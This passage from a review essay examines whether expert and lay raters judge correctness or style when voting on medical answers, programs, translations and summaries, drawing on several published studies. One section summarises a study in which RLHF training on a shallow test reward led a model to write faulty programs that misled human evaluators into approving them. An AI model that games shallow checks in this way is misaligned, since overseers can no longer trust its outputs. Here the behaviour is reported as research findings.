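A halo effect would make the 2.1% too low, because clinicians would adjust their ratings to agree with their votes. It would also inflate the fits in both main groups, since the same clinicians rated clarity and completeness, though it would not affect length. The 2.1% also leaves out errors the clinician missed. If an answer gave a wrong dose and the clinician didn't notice, the answer would count as accurate, and a vote for it would not count as a contradiction.

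One remedy would be to collect votes from one group of clinicians and ratings from another. The second group might still give higher ratings to answers they liked, but no clinician could adjust ratings to match their own vote. Clinicians often disagree about accuracy, though, which would also weaken the fit between ratings and votes, so researchers would need several raters for each answer.

### Completeness counted as surface

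The 0.588 for surface features is not a measure of style, because it includes completeness, which is a matter of substance.

Other medical evaluations also treat completeness as part of an answer's substance. In *HealMed* (2026), an evaluation of models' medical answers in several languages, an answer gets the top score for completeness only if it includes all the information essential to a clinically appropriate response. An answer that omits major clinically important information scores 2 out of 5, and unimportant details earn no credit. *Editing with AI* (2025), a study of how doctors revise model-written answers to patients, lists completeness, accuracy and harmlessness as three key qualities. Longer answers in that study tended to be more complete but risked overwhelming patients.

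MOOVE's scale makes the criteria even harder to separate, because an answer can score −1 for omitting a key constraint. A clinician who notices a missing warning might therefore lower the ratings for accuracy, harmlessness and completeness together. This would add to the shared part of the fit even if style had no influence.

Even the 0.180 that belongs only to the surface group may largely reflect completeness. If two answers are equally accurate and harmless but one also covers a second treatment option, a vote for that answer would add to the 0.180, although the clinician chose it for its content. Because Elhassan and colleagues fitted length, clarity and completeness together, their result doesn't give an upper or lower limit for style. Moving completeness into the other group and refitting both would be a simple improvement.

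They find that winning answers were systematically longer than losing ones, and call this a verbosity bias. But clinical questions often involve a patient's age, kidney function and other medicines, so longer answers may win because they cover more of the case.

### Preferred models and safe models

Elhassan and colleagues also base their argument on how whole models rank. They used the Bradley–Terry method to calculate how strongly each model was preferred, and compared this with the share of its answers that clinicians scored −1 or −2 for harmlessness. They report a correlation of −0.61, and a rank correlation of −0.64.

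These figures do not match the paper's own table. For the 12 models listed there, the correlation between preference strength and failure rate is about −0.06 by either method. The study covers 13 models, but including the missing one could bring the rank correlation to about −0.27 at most. Also, if −0.61 relates failures to preference strength, clinicians preferred the safer models, which would contradict the paper's argument. The figure of −0.06 fits the argument better, since it means that a model's place in the ranking is almost unrelated to its failure rate.

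Yet a correlation near zero is also weak evidence about what clinicians value, because the models answered different questions. Models that can read images received the ECGs, for which 89.9% of answers failed on accuracy or harmlessness. Such a model could fail often because of the ECGs and still win half of its votes against rivals that failed on them too. Comparing ratings within each vote avoids this problem, since both answers address the same question.

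In the paper, the model clinicians most preferred failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of its ratings, while the second most preferred, a more conservative model, failed in 7.2%. Their strengths of 0.82 and 0.73 mean that clinicians would choose the first over the second about 52% of the time, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Clinicians therefore liked the two models about equally, even though one was safer. This shows that the ranking is a poor guide to safety, but not that clinicians preferred the less safe model.

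As a remedy, Elhassan and colleagues reverse every vote in which the clinician rated the rejected answer higher on accuracy or harmlessness, then recalculate the ranking. This reverses between 4.0% and 6.1% of the fully rated votes. Several models change places in the new ranking, as expected when models are this close. But this method can't correct a vote for an answer whose errors the clinician never noticed.

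### Formatting in clinicians' votes

MedArena is a website like Arena that admits only clinicians. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report 1,571 votes on 12 models by November 2025, from 357 clinicians who asked their own questions. Most were physicians, and 62% had at least five years of licensed practice. The clinicians voted for one of two answers, a tie or neither, and could add a reason. Nobody rated the answers for accuracy, so the votes show which answers clinicians preferred but not whether those answers were more accurate. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that persuasive but incorrect answers could win too often.

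To test whether style influenced the votes, they added differences in formatting and length to the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula still gives each model a separate strength, and the coefficients show how much a one-standard-deviation difference in a feature changes the result. The last column applies each coefficient to two otherwise evenly matched answers.

| Feature | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval | Chance of winning with one standard deviation more |
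|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 0.631 | 0.297 to 1.008 | 65% |
| Lists | −0.399 | −0.751 to −0.053 | 40% |
| Length | 0.118 | −0.073 to 0.322 | 53% |
| Citations | 0.113 | −0.096 to 0.316 | 53% |
| Headers | 0.085 | −0.057 to 0.219 | 52% |

Clinicians tended to choose answers with more bold text and fewer lists. These two effects partly cancel when every item in a list starts with a bold phrase, a format models often use. An answer with one standard deviation more of both than its competitor would win about 56% of the time. The effects of features that usually occur together are also hard to separate with 1,571 votes, so the individual coefficients are less certain than their sum.

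Winning answers had a median of 4,386 characters and losing ones 3,804, a highly significant difference, but the coefficient for length is not significant. The formula also includes each model's strength, so the length coefficient depends mostly on how the same models' answers vary in length from one question to the next. If the better models write longer answers, the formula counts that difference as part of their strength. The confidence interval, from a 48% to a 58% chance of winning, is also wide enough to allow a real preference for length.

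Wu and colleagues also compared the models' ratings with and without these adjustments, found a correlation of 0.96, and concluded that style differences do not significantly affect the ranking. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know roughly which models clinicians prefer, although the adjustment lowered the highest-rated model in their comparison by 46 points and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, near the bottom, by 50. The correlation does not mean that style accounts for only 4% of the votes. If all 12 models used bold text equally often on average, bold text could decide a fifth of the votes and leave the ranking unchanged, because every model would gain and lose about as many votes from it.

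Formatting may have influenced votes partly because clinicians voted quickly. They spent an average of two and a half minutes on a pair, but the median was 55 seconds. Two answers of typical length contain about 1,300 words, which take more than five minutes to read at an ordinary pace, and only about a tenth of the evaluations lasted that long. Many clinicians must have voted without reading every line, though they know what to look for and can skip what they already know. Bold text draws a hurried reader's attention, so it could have helped them find the correct answer or caused them to miss an error in the plain text.

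### The reasons clinicians gave

Only 153 of the 1,571 votes came with a reason, and GPT-4o-mini sorted each reason into one of five categories. About a third cited depth and detail, and about a fifth cited accuracy and clinical validity. The rest cited presentation, references or miscellaneous points. Stanford HAI's *MedArena* (2025), an announcement based on about the first 1,200 votes, reported 32% for depth and detail.

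With so few written reasons, chance alone could move the share citing accuracy by six percentage points in either direction. Clinicians who write reasons may also differ from those who don't. For example, a pathologist annoyed by an invented finding on a slide has more motivation to comment than one who found both answers fine.

The categories also understate correctness. One clinician complained that a model had cited a nonexistent reference, and another pointed to a 2024 guideline that had changed a treatment threshold. Both comments went under references, though each concerns whether an answer is true. A similar complaint about a made-up paper in a medical journal went under accuracy. Each reason could have only one category, so a comment that praised both the formatting and the additional information counted as presentation.

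The reasons clinicians give for their votes also depend on the question. Depth and detail made up 75% of the reasons for documentation tasks, such as drafting a template for examining a thyroid nodule. Presentation and clarity made up 60% for messages to patients. There is often little to get wrong in these tasks, and the clinician asked for a clear explanation. Clinicians who cite clarity there may still put accuracy first when they ask about a drug dose.

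### The reasons professionals gave in GDPval

OpenAI collected reasons from a much wider range of professionals for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well models do real office work. The company recruited people from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, pharmacists and engineers, with an average of 14 years' experience. They wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck, and each task came with a professional's finished version. Other professionals in the same occupation compared this version with a model's, without being told which was which, and explained their choice in writing. Each comparison took them more than an hour on average, so haste is less likely to explain their choices than those made on MedArena.

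Patwardhan and colleagues grouped the explanations by topic. The most common reason Gemini, Grok and Claude lost was that they failed to follow instructions. Gemini and Grok, for example, omitted promised files, ignored the data supplied with the task or used the wrong file format. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. Every model sometimes invented data or miscalculated, but such errors were not the most common reason for any model's losses. A 2026 poster from the same team, also titled *GDPval*, still describes failure to follow instructions as the main problem across models, although by then the best model matched or beat the professionals in about 74% of comparisons, up from 48%.

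Work that doesn't follow instructions usually falls short in substance. A missing spreadsheet makes the work incomplete, and a forecast that ignores the client's figures is likely to be wrong, so this evidence doesn't suggest that professionals care only about appearance.

GPT-5's losses come closer to a penalty for style, but "formatting" here includes more than appearance. Over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. The squares are ugly, but text that runs off a slide can't be read. Even flaws that only affect appearance can matter in work that a client will see, more than in a chatbot's answer to a private question.

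Patwardhan and colleagues then instructed GPT-5 to inspect its pages as images and correct any problems. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. This is closer to an experiment on style than anything in MedArena, but the instructions also included checking for correctness and avoiding wordiness, so some of the gain may have come from better content. Most of the PowerPoint files still had serious errors, though, and fixing those might have raised the win rate further.

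Claude Opus 4.1 had the best overall results in the 2025 comparison and stood out for its layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. Claude did better on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, and GPT-5 did better on plain text, where layout counts for less. Professionals may therefore weigh layout according to the kind of output rather than always putting it first, just as MedArena's clinicians cited clarity more often for messages to patients.

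Patwardhan and colleagues also asked other professionals how bad GPT-5's losing work was. These raters considered about 29% of it unfit for use, including 3% that would have been catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of the ratings, they thought GPT-5's version was better than the professional's. Nearly half of the ratings were for work that was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. As in MOOVE, many votes were between two usable answers, so the voters must have chosen based on something other than a serious error.

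### Stated reasons and fitted weights

A rater's reason for choosing an answer describes how two particular answers differed, not how much the rater cares about that difference. A pharmacist might always choose the more accurate answer when she sees a difference in accuracy, but see one in only 20 of 100 pairs. She would then cite accuracy 20 times and detail or clarity 80 times. Counting her reasons would make accuracy look like a minor concern, even though it matters more to her than anything else.

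This could explain why only a fifth of MedArena's reasons mention accuracy, while MOOVE's clinicians rated the chosen answer more accurate in 61% of votes. The questions and models also differed, and a clinician who has to fill in an accuracy score may notice differences she would not otherwise mention. Another possible explanation is the halo effect, since some of MOOVE's clinicians may have given an answer a higher accuracy score because they liked its detail. If they did, the 61% overestimates how often accuracy decided the vote. The fifth is probably an underestimate.

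Fitted weights avoid some of these problems. In the study of professors' salaries, fitted weights predicted people's decisions better than the weights those people stated. MedArena reports both clinicians' reasons and fitted weights, and the two are broadly compatible. Clinicians often cited detail, but length had no clear effect on their votes, which makes sense if by detail they meant useful content rather than length. One clinician praised an answer for offering more than "just a list", and lists had a negative coefficient. References accounted for only about a tenth of the reasons, and citations had no clear effect on the votes.

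MedArena's formula contains no measure of correctness, so it can't show how clinicians weigh a wrong dose against bold text. MOOVE's formula does include a measure of correctness, but it depends on the voter's own impression. Voters' reasons for their choices would be most useful for pairs in which correctness and presentation favor different answers and researchers already know where the error is. If a physician chose an answer that wrongly gave the paracetamol dose as 6 grams and wrote that it was clearer, the researchers could ask whether she had noticed the dose.

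## Code: programmers' preferences checked against tests

Researchers can check a programmer's choice between two programs by running both and seeing which one works. This test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, although it covers only part of what makes a program good. To check whether a physician chose the more accurate of two answers, researchers usually need other physicians, who may disagree with her or share her tastes.

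### Scoring a choice against hidden tests

Suppose someone asks for a function that counts the even and odd digits in an integer. Program A is plain and works. Program B has tidy names and helpful comments. It reads the number one character at a time, so it works on 123 but crashes on −12, where it treats the minus sign as a digit.

A test is an input paired with the output it should produce, such as −12 and "one even, one odd". Researchers run both programs on a set of tests that the programmer hasn't seen, and count a program as correct only if it passes all of them. Here A passes and B fails, so the correct vote is for A.

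A failed test is good evidence of a fault if the test itself is right. A pass is weaker evidence, since B would pass any number of tests that used only positive numbers. Tests like these also don't measure whether a colleague could read and maintain the program or whether an attacker could misuse it, and they may not cover everything the user asked for. *SWE-IF* (2025) lists 30 kinds of additional coding instructions that software can check. A score that combined passing tests with following such instructions correlated best with human preference. So someone who votes against the program that passed its tests may have a good reason, such as an instruction that only the other program followed.

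### Developers judging one quality at a time

In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024), Liu, Nguyen and colleagues had 18 software developers compare pairs of Python programs. Nearly all the developers had more than two years of programming experience. In 660 pairs, one program was a correct solution written by a person and the other was a language model's attempt that had failed a test. In another 352 pairs, both programs worked but one needed fewer processor instructions. In the remaining 207, one program had a security flaw found by an automatic analyzer, and the other was a version GPT-4o had repaired.

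Three developers judged each pair on the quality in question, and the researchers used the majority verdict. Their accuracy score gives half a point for an undecided pair, so lost points can come from either undecided pairs or wrong verdicts, which the table shows separately.

| | Correctness | Efficiency | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported accuracy score | 84.9% | 74.9% | 59.7% |
| Chose the better program | 75.5% | 69.6% | 22.7% |
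| Undecided | 18.8% | 10.6% | 73.9% |
| Chose the worse program | 5.7% | 19.8% | 3.4% |
| Chose the better program when they decided | 93% | 78% | 87% |
| Judgments made with "very high" confidence | 31.8% | 11.3% | 19.2% |

The developers rarely mistook a faulty program for the correct one, but in nearly a fifth of the pairs they couldn't tell which was which. When they judged security alone, they called almost three-quarters of the pairs equally secure. They had no reason to trade security off against tidy code, so they probably didn't see the flaw.

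In one security pair, both programs looked up a running process by its number. One passed the request through the command shell, so an attacker could have deleted files by entering a command instead of a number. All three developers preferred that program. A correctness task required counting certain lower-case letters, and all three overlooked the word "lower-case".

The flaws were detectable, since Mistral Large 2, a language model from 2024, scored 99.5% on the same security pairs. The model may have learned the patterns that the analyzer looks for, and developers may sometimes have been right to consider a flagged line harmless in its context. Still, Liu and colleagues conclude that generalist programmers may lack the specialist knowledge to judge security. Someone hiring a "coding expert" to label programs therefore needs to ask which areas of coding the person is expert in.

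The developers could report low confidence in a judgment, but none did so for any of the three qualities. An employer who sent only low-confidence judgments to a specialist would therefore have sent none of the security flaws the developers missed.

If the developers had been asked for ordinary preference labels, they would have had to say which program they would rather use even in the undecided pairs, where both programs seemed equally secure. They could have chosen based on readability or habit. A model trained on such choices would learn little about security, even if every developer cared about it a great deal.

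The 84.9% for correctness may somewhat overstate how well developers can judge it. The correct program always came from a person and the faulty one from a model, so developers who recognized a model's style had a clue to the answer. The benchmark also leaves out comments by default, on the grounds that they should not affect which program is better. But in a separate experiment on two language models trained to compare programs, restoring the comments lowered accuracy on correctness from 63.0% to 59.1% for one and from 59.5% to 53.3% for the other. Liu and colleagues did not repeat this experiment with developers, so it is unclear whether reassuring comments also mislead people.

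They did ask for overall preferences in another part of the study. For 309 programming tasks, three developers each saw two programs by the same model and chose the one they would use, or skipped the pair if it was a tie. Only 145 pairs had no conflicting preferences. The researchers used these pairs to see how well language models could predict developers' choices. They did not check whether the chosen programs passed tests, so the study does not show how often developers prefer a program that fails.

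### Faults that survive a programmer's own tests

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well programmers judge code when they can run it. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind InstructGPT.) They gave ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, a series of contest problems, each with one program written by a model. The students had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. The researchers compared the students' verdicts with the results of hidden tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

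The programs came from two versions of a small model, one before and one after reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of code to train a reward model. Because evaluators in a pilot had written only about 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers instead rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward correlated with the students' later verdicts at 0.59, nearly as closely as the students' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63) and more closely than the full set of hidden tests did (0.49).

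The students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs from after training than of those from before it, though the later programs were hardly more often correct. The share of wrong verdicts rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that both versions got wrong, the students accepted 29.6% of the programs from before training and 47.9% of those from after it.

A preference for other qualities doesn't explain these mistakes well, because the students were paid to judge correctness. They earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. The programs from after training were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled branches. Confident wording made crowdworkers miss errors in prose, but the faulty programs that the students accepted were the less readable ones. The students couldn't follow the logic, so they relied on their own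 tests, which the programs passed. In one example, the program from before training passed 58.3% of the hidden tests but failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The program from after training passed only 26.8% of the hidden tests but passed every test the evaluator tried.

Error rates rose for nine of the ten evaluators, but with so few people the increase was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The reward was also designed to imitate hurried evaluators, which probably made the effect larger than it would be with training on real votes. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for passing all the tests, false approvals rose much less. The problem therefore came largely from rewarding a shallow check, and a company with good tests could avoid much of it by using them in training.

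### Failing programs that programmers still want

An older experiment shows that programmers can also value a program they have good reason to think is wrong. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) recruited 49 professional programmers at a large technology company and analyzed the ratings of 46. The participants saw a short task, its tests, a correct reference solution and a program by a model. They first judged whether the two programs did the same thing, without knowing which one came from the model. They were then told which one it was, and rated how useful it would be as a starting point and how much effort it would take to fix.

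The participants gave a rating of at least "somewhat useful" to 75 of the 77 programs that passed their tests and to 90 of the 213 (42%) that failed. One failing program counted even and odd numbers, much like program B above, and needed only a call to the absolute-value function to work. Usefulness ratings correlated more strongly with the estimated effort of fixing the program (0.94) than with its perceived accuracy (0.87).

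These programmers could see the tests and a correct solution, so they were much more likely to notice faults than Wen's students were. Some of the 90 favorable ratings probably still came from people who mistook a failing program for a correct one. The average ratings don't show how many, but the close link between usefulness and effort suggests that many raters saw a fault and considered it easy to repair.

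The 42% is not a reliable estimate for preference votes. Dibia and colleagues deliberately included many programs that failed their tests but closely resembled the reference solution, and these are the easiest to fix. They also asked programmers how useful a program was rather than which of two they preferred. A programmer who finds a nearly correct program "somewhat useful" would presumably still choose a working one if offered both. Someone who can't program has no use for code that still needs a small correction, so professionals may tolerate such errors more readily than laypeople.

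### Voting after the programs have run

Newer platforms let people run the programs before they vote. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a site like Arena that runs both programs and shows the results side by side. Both results appear together so that a faster model gains no advantage, and users can click through a web page, play a game or edit the code. The researchers collected more than 14,000 conversations in five months and kept 4,731 votes from longer conversations in which the code had run.

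To check the votes, two programmers with more than five years of experience judged 470 of the pairs again. They had to run all the code and vote within ten minutes, without seeing the original vote. One agreed with the original voters on 80.4% of pairs and the other on 86.0%. The two agreed with each other on 83.2%, the average of those figures, so by this measure the original votes predicted an expert's choice as well, on average, as another expert's votes did.

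This agreement is far closer than that between Wu and Aji's crowd and their better-educated raters, but it doesn't show that laypeople judge like experts when they can run the programs, because many of the original voters may have been programmers. The researchers advertised the site in open-source communities and recruited 15 volunteers with programming experience to add votes. Agreement also doesn't show that the choices were correct, because experts and other voters may both like an attractive web page and overlook faults in its code.

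However, an attractive page can be what the user asked for. Web design made up 36.1% of the requests and games another 16.0%, and in these a clumsy layout is partly a failure to meet the request. Zhuo and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements between the experts to pairs of programs that both worked but handled input or error messages differently.

People who run a program may still not test it thoroughly. In 72% of the recorded sessions with a web page, game or similar program, people interacted with it for 30 seconds or less. That is long enough to notice a blank screen or a dead button, but rarely long enough to find an unusual input that crashes the program. A security flaw usually wouldn't be visible on the screen at all.

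Zhuo and colleagues compared the site's ranking of models with the ranking from BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks scored by tests, and found a rank correlation of 0.43. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking for coding questions was higher, at 0.68. They did not score the votes against hidden tests. The lower correlation with BigCodeBench does not establish that voters care more about presentation than about working code, because the two sets of tasks are very different and the site ranks only ten models. With so few models, a correlation of 0.43 is compatible with anything from no relation to a close one. *Copilot Arena* (2025), which gathered over 11,604 votes from people using a coding assistant, also produced a ranking unlike those from fixed tests or chat votes, and suggests that differences in the tasks could explain this.

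### Whether time or test results change the choice

None of these studies had programmers choose between the same two programs with and without test results, or with more and less time, so the evidence on how test results and time affect their choices is indirect.

Extra time seems to help little unless the programmer knows what to look for. Liu's developers spent about nine minutes on each efficiency or security pair and 6.8 minutes on each correctness pair, yet did worse on the efficiency and security pairs. Wen's students spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after training (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but made more mistakes. Harder pairs naturally take longer, so these figures don't prove that extra time is useless, but they do show that it doesn't guarantee a correct label.

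A test that exposes the fault is more promising. The faulty programs from before training typically failed the first test a student wrote, and the students accepted fewer of them. But the students were judging correctness, and one failed test is enough to show that a program is incorrect. A programmer voting on preference could see B crash on −12 and still choose it because she finds it easier to read and knows how to fix it.

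In BigCodeArena, Zhuo and colleagues asked 15 language models to predict users' votes, first from the code alone and then with the results of running it. Thirteen predicted better with the results. GPT-4o, for example, went from 54.6% to 63.8% correct, with three options to choose from. This improvement is what one would expect if the results influenced people's votes, but it doesn't show how the same people would have voted after only reading the code.

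An inexpensive experiment could test this directly. Programmers would choose between A and B, see both programs' output for −12, and choose again. A control group would instead see the output for 123, which both programs get right, to show how many people switch without good reason. The researchers would also have to tell participants whether the program is to be used as it stands or as a starting point, since Dibia's results suggest that this affects how much a small fault counts.

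### Programmers and everyone else

None of these studies compares programmers with non-programmers on the same pairs or reports how experienced programmers' choices differ from novices'. In Liu's team, 43% of the developers rated their Python as advanced and the rest as intermediate, but the results combine the two groups. Wen and colleagues list the lack of evaluators with different abilities as a limitation of their experiment.

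We therefore don't know whether programmers give working code more weight than laypeople do, or even how many more faults they find. The answer probably depends on what raters can see. A layperson who sees only the source code must judge it mostly by its length, its comments and the model's explanation. Once the program runs, anyone can tell that a button doesn't work, so the gap between programmers and laypeople might nearly disappear for such faults. Running the program wouldn't help either group spot the shell command that could delete files, and Liu's developers missed it too.

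## Translation, summaries and creative writing

Language researchers compared professionals with crowdworkers long before chatbots existed. A translation, like a program, can be judged on more than taste, because it either conveys what the original says or doesn't. A reader who doesn't know the source language can judge only how well the translation reads.

### Claims of parity with human translators

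The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the field's main contest between translation systems. According to *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), the contestants at first rated one another's translations, but by 2020 the organizers were using researchers and crowdworkers to save money.

In 2018, Hassan and colleagues claimed that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. Bilingual crowdworkers, scoring individual sentences, had rated the two kinds of translation about equally. In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) had professional translators and non-experts rank the translations again. The professionals agreed with one another more often than the non-experts did and were better at telling human translations from the machine's. When Toral and colleagues used only texts originally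 written in Chinese, not translated into it, they found evidence that the system did not match human translators.

*Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018) examined another possible explanation, missing context, by having raters judge whole documents. If a translation gives the same official two different titles in consecutive sentences, a rater who sees one sentence at a time won't notice the inconsistency. Rater expertise was therefore only one of several reasons why the parity claim looked stronger than it was.

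*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) adds that the studies supporting crowdsourced evaluation used older systems, so their findings may not apply to better ones. This also limits Snow and colleagues' case for crowds. As translations improve, the remaining errors become harder for an untrained reader to notice.

### Scoring translations by their errors

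Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark errors using a version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), instead of only giving an overall score. The translator reads each segment, usually a sentence, in the context of its document, highlights up to five errors, and gives each a category and a severity. Most major errors add 5 points to the segment's score and most minor ones add 1, but a minor punctuation error adds only 0.1. A segment too garbled to analyze scores 25. A segment with one major mistranslation, one slightly awkward phrase and one misplaced quotation mark would score 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1, and one with no errors would score 0.

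The researchers chose these weights, trying values from 1 to 10 for a major error and settling on 5 because it separated the systems well and kept the ranking stable. MQM therefore mainly measures which errors translators detect, rather than how much those errors would affect their preferences.

But translators do decide how severe an error is. In the English–German translations, they called 24% of accuracy errors major, compared with 2% of fluency errors. Accuracy errors made up 62% of the penalty points given to machine translations for English–German and 70% for Chinese–English, while fluency errors made up 13% and 11%. This suggests that translators consider wrong meaning worse than clumsy wording. No crowdworkers marked errors in the same way, so we can't tell whether they would have judged severity differently.

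### The same scale with different raters

Freitag and colleagues used MQM to re-evaluate leading entries from WMT's 2020 contest alongside human translations. They also had crowdworkers and a separate group of six professional translators score the same material from 0 to 6. Comparing these two groups shows the effect of changing the raters more clearly than comparing MQM with the original contest, which also used a different method.

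The table shows where the human translations placed among ten entries, or nine in WMT's Chinese–English ranking.

| Translation | WMT raters | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, human B | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| German, human A | 4th | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| German, human paraphrase | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| English, human A | Not ranked | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
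| English, human B | 9th | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |

Professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation, whichever method they used. Crowdworkers did not, but their English–German ranking was still close to the professionals' on the same scale (rank correlation 0.94). For Chinese–English, the correlation was only about 0.3, but the machine translation systems were very close in quality, so small errors in the average scores could easily change their order.

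The scores differed more than the ranks. For English–German, the crowd gave the best human translation 5.31 and the best machine translation 5.11, while the professionals gave them 5.16 and 3.95. The professionals scored the human translation only 0.15 lower than the crowd did, but the machine translation 1.16 lower.

The scores alone don't show whether crowdworkers missed errors, rated carelessly or gave correctness little weight. But Freitag and colleagues cite earlier work in which crowdworkers lacked knowledge of translation and accepted subtle errors more readily, so missed errors are likely part of the explanation.

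The paraphrased German translation looks like a test of style. Linguists reworded an existing translation as much as possible, using synonyms and different sentence structures. WMT's raters ranked it last, and Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. WMT's English–German raters were researchers and translators, not crowdworkers. On the 0–6 scale, the crowd scored the paraphrase 0.16 to 0.27 points below the other two human translations, while the professionals scored it 0.58 to 0.84 points below them. The professionals also found more accuracy errors in it, so the rewording had apparently changed some of the meaning. The crowd ranked the paraphrase below two machine systems largely because they gave human and machine translations similar scores.

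### Translation contests in 2025 and 2026

WMT now relies mainly on people with translation experience or strong knowledge of both languages. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 contest's annotators, who included professional translators, linguists, students and a screened "expert crowd". Most used Error Span Annotation (ESA), marking errors as minor or major and then scoring the segment from 0 to 100. Unlike with MQM, annotators using ESA decide how much the errors count. Marking errors first should tie the scores more closely to them, as it did in Hosking and colleagues' experiment.

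These annotators no longer consistently prefer human work. Human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in it for 14. The contest used different languages, texts and methods from the 2020 one, so the results don't directly measure progress. The professionals in 2020 were judging the systems of that time, and the newer results show that a preference for human translations isn't a reliable sign of expertise.

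Professionals' judgments also depend on how many translations they see at once. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, had professional translators score English–Japanese translations one at a time or side by side. The human translation ranked fifth of ten when they saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three. With three, they took 54 seconds per segment instead of 78, and two translators' scores for the same translation differed by 17 points on average instead of 20. WMT (2026) plans to use side-by-side evaluation this year, with no human reference translation for many language pairs.

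Training also doesn't guarantee that a translator will find every error. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2025), highly skilled translators using a more detailed method marked 90% of the errors that WMT's assessors had found, while the assessors had marked only 21% of the errors that the skilled translators found. The skilled translators may have noticed more, but they may also have counted more doubtful phrases as errors, which would raise the 90% figure and lower the 21% figure.

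*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) measured how closely different rounds of human error marking overlapped. The highest score was 0.51, where 1 means identical markings. Any gap between experts and crowdworkers in translation therefore depends on which experts researchers hire and how they ask those experts to look for errors.

### Labels of factual consistency

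Checking a summary for factual consistency requires less specialist knowledge, because the rater can check whether the source text supports the summary's claims. The rater doesn't have to decide whether the source is true or which summary reads better.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, checked the labels in four datasets, one each of summaries, dialogue replies, factual claims and paraphrases. They had several language models relabel 160 examples from each. Where the models' combined answer differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing either label, then discussed any disagreements.

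| Dataset | Models disagreed with the original label | Original label found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| Dialogue replies | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| Factual claims | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

In one example, the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The dialogue reply, "She is the nominee in 2016", was originally mislabeled as inconsistent.

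The percentages could be too low, because the researchers didn't recheck examples where the models agreed with the original label, so any mistakes they shared stayed in the data. Good agreement between the original annotators hadn't prevented these errors. The dialogue dataset had a reported Krippendorff's alpha of 0.7, yet more than a fifth of the sampled labels were wrong.

Nahum and colleagues also had three Mechanical Turk workers relabel each of 400 examples. The workers' kappa was 0.07, barely above chance. The two researchers' kappa was 0.49 before they discussed their disagreements and 0.85 afterward, so only the first figure measures independent agreement. Comparing 0.49 with 0.07 understates the researchers' advantage, because they judged only examples on which the models and the original labels disagreed. On such examples, the workers' kappa was about zero.

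Combining three workers' votes did little to improve accuracy, because the majority labels were also close to random when compared with the corrected ones. In Snow and colleagues' results, by contrast, a few workers together could match an expert. Nahum and colleagues deliberately used workers with minimal qualifications, although they checked every submission and rejected clearly poor work. Workers who labeled more examples were more accurate, either because they learned or because careful workers stayed longer.

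Annotators judged only whether a text was consistent with its source, so it is unlikely that the errors came from weighting correctness too low relative to style. A worker could still have mistaken a fluent summary for an accurate one, but carelessness or misunderstanding the task is enough to explain labels this close to random. The "experts" were researchers who knew the guidelines well, not domain experts, so their advantage is better evidence for the value of care and practice than for that of professional training.

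SummEval, a collection of 1,600 summaries released in 2021, had already shown a similar gap. Five crowdworkers and three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 for relevance, coherence, fluency and factual consistency. Nahum and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two groups' ratings, averaged over the four criteria. If the crowdworkers had cared more about style, their fluency ratings should at least have resembled the experts'. A correlation near zero looks more like noisy ratings than a strong shared preference for good writing, although an average can hide differences between criteria.

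Replacing bad labels can change which model appears best. In Nahum and colleagues' comparison of nine models, correcting the labels moved GPT-4 from third to first and DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model they had trained for the task, from second to eighth.

### Trained writers and general readers

A story can contradict itself or ignore the request, but usually no fact makes one well-formed passage of fiction correct and another wrong. If experts and crowdworkers still disagree about which passage is better, missed factual errors can't be the reason.

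In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs with 516 college-educated readers recruited through Prolific. The writers and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The writers and models received the same samples of the author's work and the same detailed description of what the passage should contain.

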